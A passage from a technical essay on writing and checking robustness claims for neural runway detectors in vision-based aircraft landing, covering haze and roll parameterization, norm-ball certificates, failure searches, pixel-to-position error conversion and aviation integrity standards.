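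The first reply matters less for a landing camera than for photographs in general, because haze, roll and exposure all have equations that a claim can refer to without defining similarity. The evidence for the last point is mixed. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) measures how well robustness to one type of perturbation carries over to others, on the view that no single, simple type is likely to represent real conditions. In Paterson and colleagues' tests on road signs, L-infinity limits predicted haze tolerance poorly.

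Mangal and colleagues' argument that norm robustness is a minimum requirement is strongest when the budget has a physical cause. Rounding to 8 bits can shift every pixel of a full-resolution crop by up to half a gray level, so requiring a network to tolerate an L-infinity budget of 0.002 would be easy to justify, but there is no comparable reason to require 8/255.

### A procedure for writing the claim

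1. List the physical changes. One list should contain what the camera will meet in normal operation, such as haze, low sun, roll and worn paint. Another should contain what a person could cause, such as added light or new markings. For the second list, Gilmer and colleagues suggest asking what the attacker wants, what they know about the system and whether they can choose the starting scene. A lamp has the same effect on the image whether or not anyone means harm, so some changes belong on both lists but need only one test.

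2. Choose a parameter and a measured range for each change. Weather records can supply the range of visibility, and flight data the range of roll. The range shouldn't come from what a verifier happens to be able to prove.

3. Map each parameter to images. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, describe a change in three operations: move the pixels, interpolate between them, and replace each value p with ψp + φ. An existing method, DeepG, then finds two linear functions of the parameters that enclose each pixel's value over the whole range. Estornell and colleagues apply a separate transformation to each object in the scene. Haze also has the form ψp + φ, with ψ = t and φ = A(1 − t), so the same approach could give strips of ground at different distances their own transmission. They tested only movement, on simulated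 carts and pendulums. It's also worth comparing the computed images with real photographs, since Ghalan and colleagues' network reacted much more strongly to the haze equation than to their simulator's fog.

4. Check whether a certified ball already contains these images. This means finding the largest change in any network pixel, at every distance the claim covers, and comparing it with ε.

5. If no ball contains them, certify the parametric set or search it for failures, and state which of the two was done.

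6. Report what the claim excludes, including combinations. Separate proofs for haze and for roll don't cover a rolling aircraft in haze.

### A claim for visibility from 50 to 10 km

For the reference camera, a claim about haze might read:

*In daylight, 3 km from the runway threshold on a 3° approach, with the exposure fixed and airlight at 0.8 of full scale, the network places each runway corner within one camera pixel of its true position for every uniform visibility from 50 km down to 10 km.*

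The parameter is the extinction coefficient β, which rises from 0.06 to 0.30 per kilometre. The table compares this claim with a certificate for the image at 50 km.

| | Robust at ε = 8/255 | Visibility from 50 to 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities that vary | 65,536 pixel values | 1 |
| Asphalt at 3 km | Up to 8 gray levels either way | Up to 66 levels brighter |
| Paint at 3 km | Up to 8 levels either way | Up to 22 levels darker |
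| Smallest difference between paint and asphalt | 154 levels | 83 levels |
| Lowest visibility covered, for asphalt at 3 km | 37 km | 10 km |
| Sensor noise in a bright scene | Covered | Not covered |

Neither claim implies the other. The pixel-norm ball includes noise, faint speckle and small brightness shifts, while the visibility claim covers much larger changes of a single kind.

Enlarging the ball until it contains the haze would make the proof fail because of images that haze never produces. Asphalt at the far end of the runway, 6 km away, brightens by 81 gray levels, so the radius would have to be at least 81/255. At that distance, paint and asphalt differ by 142 levels in the 50 km image. A ball of this size would let the paint darken by 81 levels while the asphalt brightened by 81, which is enough to erase the markings. In the real haze, the paint and asphalt would still differ by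 34 levels.

A series of smaller balls can cover the haze instead. As β rises, a surface of value J at distance d changes at a rate of

|J − A| × d × exp(−βd),

which is never more than |J − A| / (eβ), where e is 2.718. With A at 0.8, |J − A| is at most 0.8. Between 50 and 10 km, β rises fivefold, and adding up the largest possible changes along the way gives

(0.8 / e) × ln 5 = 0.47, or 121 gray levels.

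A ball of radius 8/255 covers 16 levels, 8 on each side of its centre, so eight balls are enough for any scene, whatever surfaces it contains and however far away they are. Each ball is centred on a computed haze image and covers a fall in visibility by a factor of about 1.22. This makes Mangal and colleagues' "bedrock" argument concrete, because ordinary norm certificates can be combined into a claim about weather.

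The method needs a reasonably large ε, and no runway network has a published proof at 8/255. It would take about 600 balls at the Airbus runway detector's budget of 0.0004, and about 24 million at the Boeing key-point network's 10⁻⁸. The proofs also have to succeed on the hazier images, where the runway stands out less.

Allowing for the reference camera's averaged noise raises the number of balls from eight to nine. If airlight can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, about 120 balls are enough. Covering movement can take far more. On the averaged input, a ball of 8/255 covers a turn of only about 0.01° in each direction, so each degree of turn takes about 50 balls. Covering a degree each of turn, pitch and roll in combination would take well over 100,000, so it makes more sense to bound those angles directly.

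Even when proved, the claim doesn't cover layered fog, automatic exposure, distances other than 3 km, or runways whose images weren't part of the proof.

### Searching a range of roll and contrast

In August 2026, Theau and Ducoffe at Airbus tested a complete landing pipeline over ranges of roll and contrast instead of norm balls. They searched these ranges for failures and did not try to prove that none exist. The roll ranges went from ±2° to ±30°. They treated roll of up to 5° as ordinary crosswinds and light turbulence, 10° to 15° as heavy turbulence, and 20° to 30° as extreme conditions such as severe wind shear. In a second set of tests, they widened the contrast range along with the roll range, from factors of 0.9 to 1.1 up to factors of 0.4 to 2.5. They used 100 runway images and counted a position error above 1,000 m as a failure.

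They compared three ways of finding the worst roll and contrast:

- The gradient attack, APGD, calculates which small adjustment would increase the position error fastest, makes it and repeats. It needs access to the inside of the network and a special version of the position solver.
- Random search tries values from the range at random.
- The global search, GeoRobust, divides the range into boxes and tests the centre of each. It then subdivides the boxes that could still contain the worst case, judging by their size and the error at their centre.

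The global search found the most failures at every roll range. The gradient attack did no better than random search on roll alone and did worse when contrast also varied. With roll of up to 10° and contrast factors of 0.7 to 1.4, the median error found by the gradient attack levelled off at about 500 m, while the median found by the global search passed 1,000 m within two seconds per image. In the most extreme combination, the global search found failures in almost every image.

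Gilmer and colleagues call it a warning sign when a more powerful attacker appears to do less damage. The gradient attack used the most information about the network but found fewer failures, because it got stuck at values that were the worst only in their immediate neighbourhood. Testing with that attack alone would have made the pipeline look safer than it is.

Within about 2,600 m of the runway, the global search could make over 90% of images fail with roll of around 15°. Farther away, this took about 30°. The pipeline was therefore least tolerant of roll near the runway, where there is the least time to correct an error.

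Some of these failures may be less dangerous than they appear. When the network missed the runway, Theau and Ducoffe recorded an error of 5,000 m. An aircraft can respond to a missing position by switching to another instrument, but a wrong position that looks valid gives no warning. The survival rate combines both kinds of failure. The rotated images also have artificial edges, filled with mirrored scenery where the original photographs end.

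### Why a search without failures is not a certificate

A search tests a finite number of values, and a failure could lie between them. To rule this out, we need to know how quickly the error can change. If it changes by at most K metres per degree of roll, and the tests are h degrees apart, the error anywhere in the range is at most

largest tested error + K × h / 2.

Suppose 201 tests at intervals of 0.1° cover roll from −10° to 10°, and the largest measured error is 600 m. The error is certain to stay below 1,000 m across that range only if K, the bound on how fast the error changes with roll, is less than 8,000 m per degree. Without a proven K, the tests don't limit the error at the angles in between.

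Theau and Ducoffe prove that a finite K exists under certain conditions, but they don't calculate it. Under those conditions, the global search is guaranteed to find the worst case eventually, but not within a known number of tests. One condition is that the network keeps choosing the same detected object as the runway. If a small roll makes it switch to a taxiway, the position can jump, so the guarantee doesn't cover one of the most important failures.

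Theau and Ducoffe therefore overstate two results. They mark roll of 45°, the limit of their experiment, as the start of a "guaranteed robustness zone" because no attack within that limit reached the failure threshold. They also report that ten rounds of the global search narrowed the possible location of the worst case by over 80%. This shows where the search concentrated, but the standard form of the algorithm can return to regions it set aside, so those regions haven't been proved safe. They plan to run formal verifiers on the narrowed regions, but would need to cover the rest of the range too.

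The error limit of 1,000 m is also hard to defend for landing. A system that always reported that the aircraft was at the runway threshold would pass on every image taken within 1,000 m of the threshold. On a 3° path, misjudging the distance by 1,000 m shifts the intended height by 52 m, nearly as much as the 60 m height at which a Category I pilot must be able to see the runway or its lights.

A loose limit is reasonable at long range because a small error in pixels there causes a large error in estimated distance. In a 1,024-pixel image with a 60° field of view, a runway 45 m wide is less than 7 pixels across at 6 km, and misjudging its width by one pixel can cause an error of about 1,000 m. At 1 km, the same runway is 40 pixels across, and its width would have to be misjudged by 20 pixels to cause the same error. A limit that tightened as the aircraft approached would be more informative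 than a single value.

### Converting pixel error into position error

The visibility claim limits each corner's error to one camera pixel. The table gives the approximate errors in sideways position and distance that result for the reference camera and a runway 45 m wide. The sideways figures apply if all the corners shift together by one pixel and another instrument supplies the aircraft's attitude. The distance figures apply if the two near corners move one pixel towards each other and the solver calculates distance from the gap between them.

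| Distance | Runway width | Sideways error | Distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km | 16 pixels | 2.8 m | 860 m |
| 3 km | 32 pixels | 1.4 m | 200 m |
| 1 km | 95 pixels | 0.5 m | 21 m |

The same pixel tolerance therefore allows a distance error about 40 times larger at 6 km than at 1 km. To keep the distance error below 50 m at 3 km, each corner would have to stay within about a quarter of a pixel. The allowed error also depends on which pixels the tolerance is measured in, since one pixel of the averaged network input is almost ten camera pixels wide.

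A real solver uses all four corners and may also have to estimate the attitude. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* simulates this for a camera whose focal length in pixels is about 3.5 times the reference camera's. With random errors of one pixel (standard deviation) in each corner coordinate, the position error that could go undetected at 2 km was over 700 m along the flight path, and 24 to 52 m sideways and in height. When the attitude was known, these limits fell below 140 m along the path, and to about 2.5 m sideways and 6 m in height.

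These limits allow for random noise and one badly misplaced corner. With only four corners and an unknown attitude, the method can't check for two misplaced corners. Haze or a bright light could affect several corners together, so these limits may not hold for either.

In *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) avoid the conversion by starting from the aircraft's position. They divide the possible positions and pitch angles into small boxes and use the camera's geometry to calculate which pixels the runway's edges could occupy from each box. The system compares the image with these predictions to find the boxes the aircraft could be in. If a neural network's estimate falls outside these boxes, the system replaces it with the centre of the possible region.

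The result is a limit on the aircraft's position error, with no pixel budget. It applies only to black and white images with no grays, from a camera that records changes in brightness. The proof also assumes that other objects stay clear of the runway's edges in the image and don't look like a runway. A parallel taxiway could break the second assumption.

### From one image to a whole approach

At 30 frames per second, a one-minute approach produces 1,800 images. Neighbouring images are almost identical because an aircraft flying at 250 km/h moves only 2.3 m between frames. At 3 km away, the runway's width in the image grows by one pixel only about every 40 frames. Sensor noise changes from frame to frame, but haze, paint and a steady lamp stay the same.

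A pass rate for single images doesn't determine how many approaches succeed. Suppose a network fails on 1% of images and an approach contains about 1,800 images. If the failures are independent, almost every approach will have some, about 18 on average, but they will be scattered and a filter can probably remove them. If the failures all come from the same conditions, 99 approaches in 100 may have no failures while the network fails throughout the other one. Averaging over 30 images would reduce an independent one-pixel error to about 0.18 pixels but leave a shared one-pixel error unchanged.

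In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) searched for failures over a whole simulated landing. They wrote requirements for how the flight should develop over time and checked them against data from two real flights. The simulated aircraft, a Beechcraft Baron 58, flies the last 800 m to a runway at Ann Arbor. A filter predicts where the runway's landmarks should appear in each frame. If the detected points are too far from their previous positions, the system uses the prediction instead. This can remove a sudden error, but an error that grows slowly may pass as normal movement.

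A proof for a whole approach would have to treat the aircraft's position as another parameter, because certificates for separate images don't cover the positions between them. Estornell and colleagues do this in their simulations. They calculate the range of images the camera could record, the range of control actions those images could cause, and then the range of states the system could reach, which becomes the starting point for the next step. Nobody seems to have done the same for a landing network with haze, roll and changing light all included. Theau and Ducoffe leave video to future work.

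Another option is to certify each image during the flight. Mangal and colleagues describe systems that withhold their output whenever this check fails. They report that checking a small network after training could take up to five minutes per image, in which time a landing camera would record 9,000 more images. They expect checks to be faster for networks designed for certification from the start.

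### What aviation standards ask for

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* explains that ICAO and FAA navigation standards define integrity in terms of position. The system calculates a protection level, a bound that the position error will exceed only with a specified small probability, even if a fault goes undetected. It compares this with an alert limit, the largest error the operation can tolerate. If the protection level is larger, the system declares itself unavailable and the aircraft relies on other instruments.

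To fit this framework, a robustness claim would need to include the operating conditions, the position error in each direction and the probability of exceeding that error without warning. That probability is hard to establish for a neural network. Historical records show how often navigation satellites fail, but there are no comparable records of how often a network misplaces runway corners, so the simulation used an assumed failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per corner. With an alert limit of 140 m along the flight path, the simulated system would be available at 2 km if another instrument supplied the attitude, but not if the camera had to estimate it.
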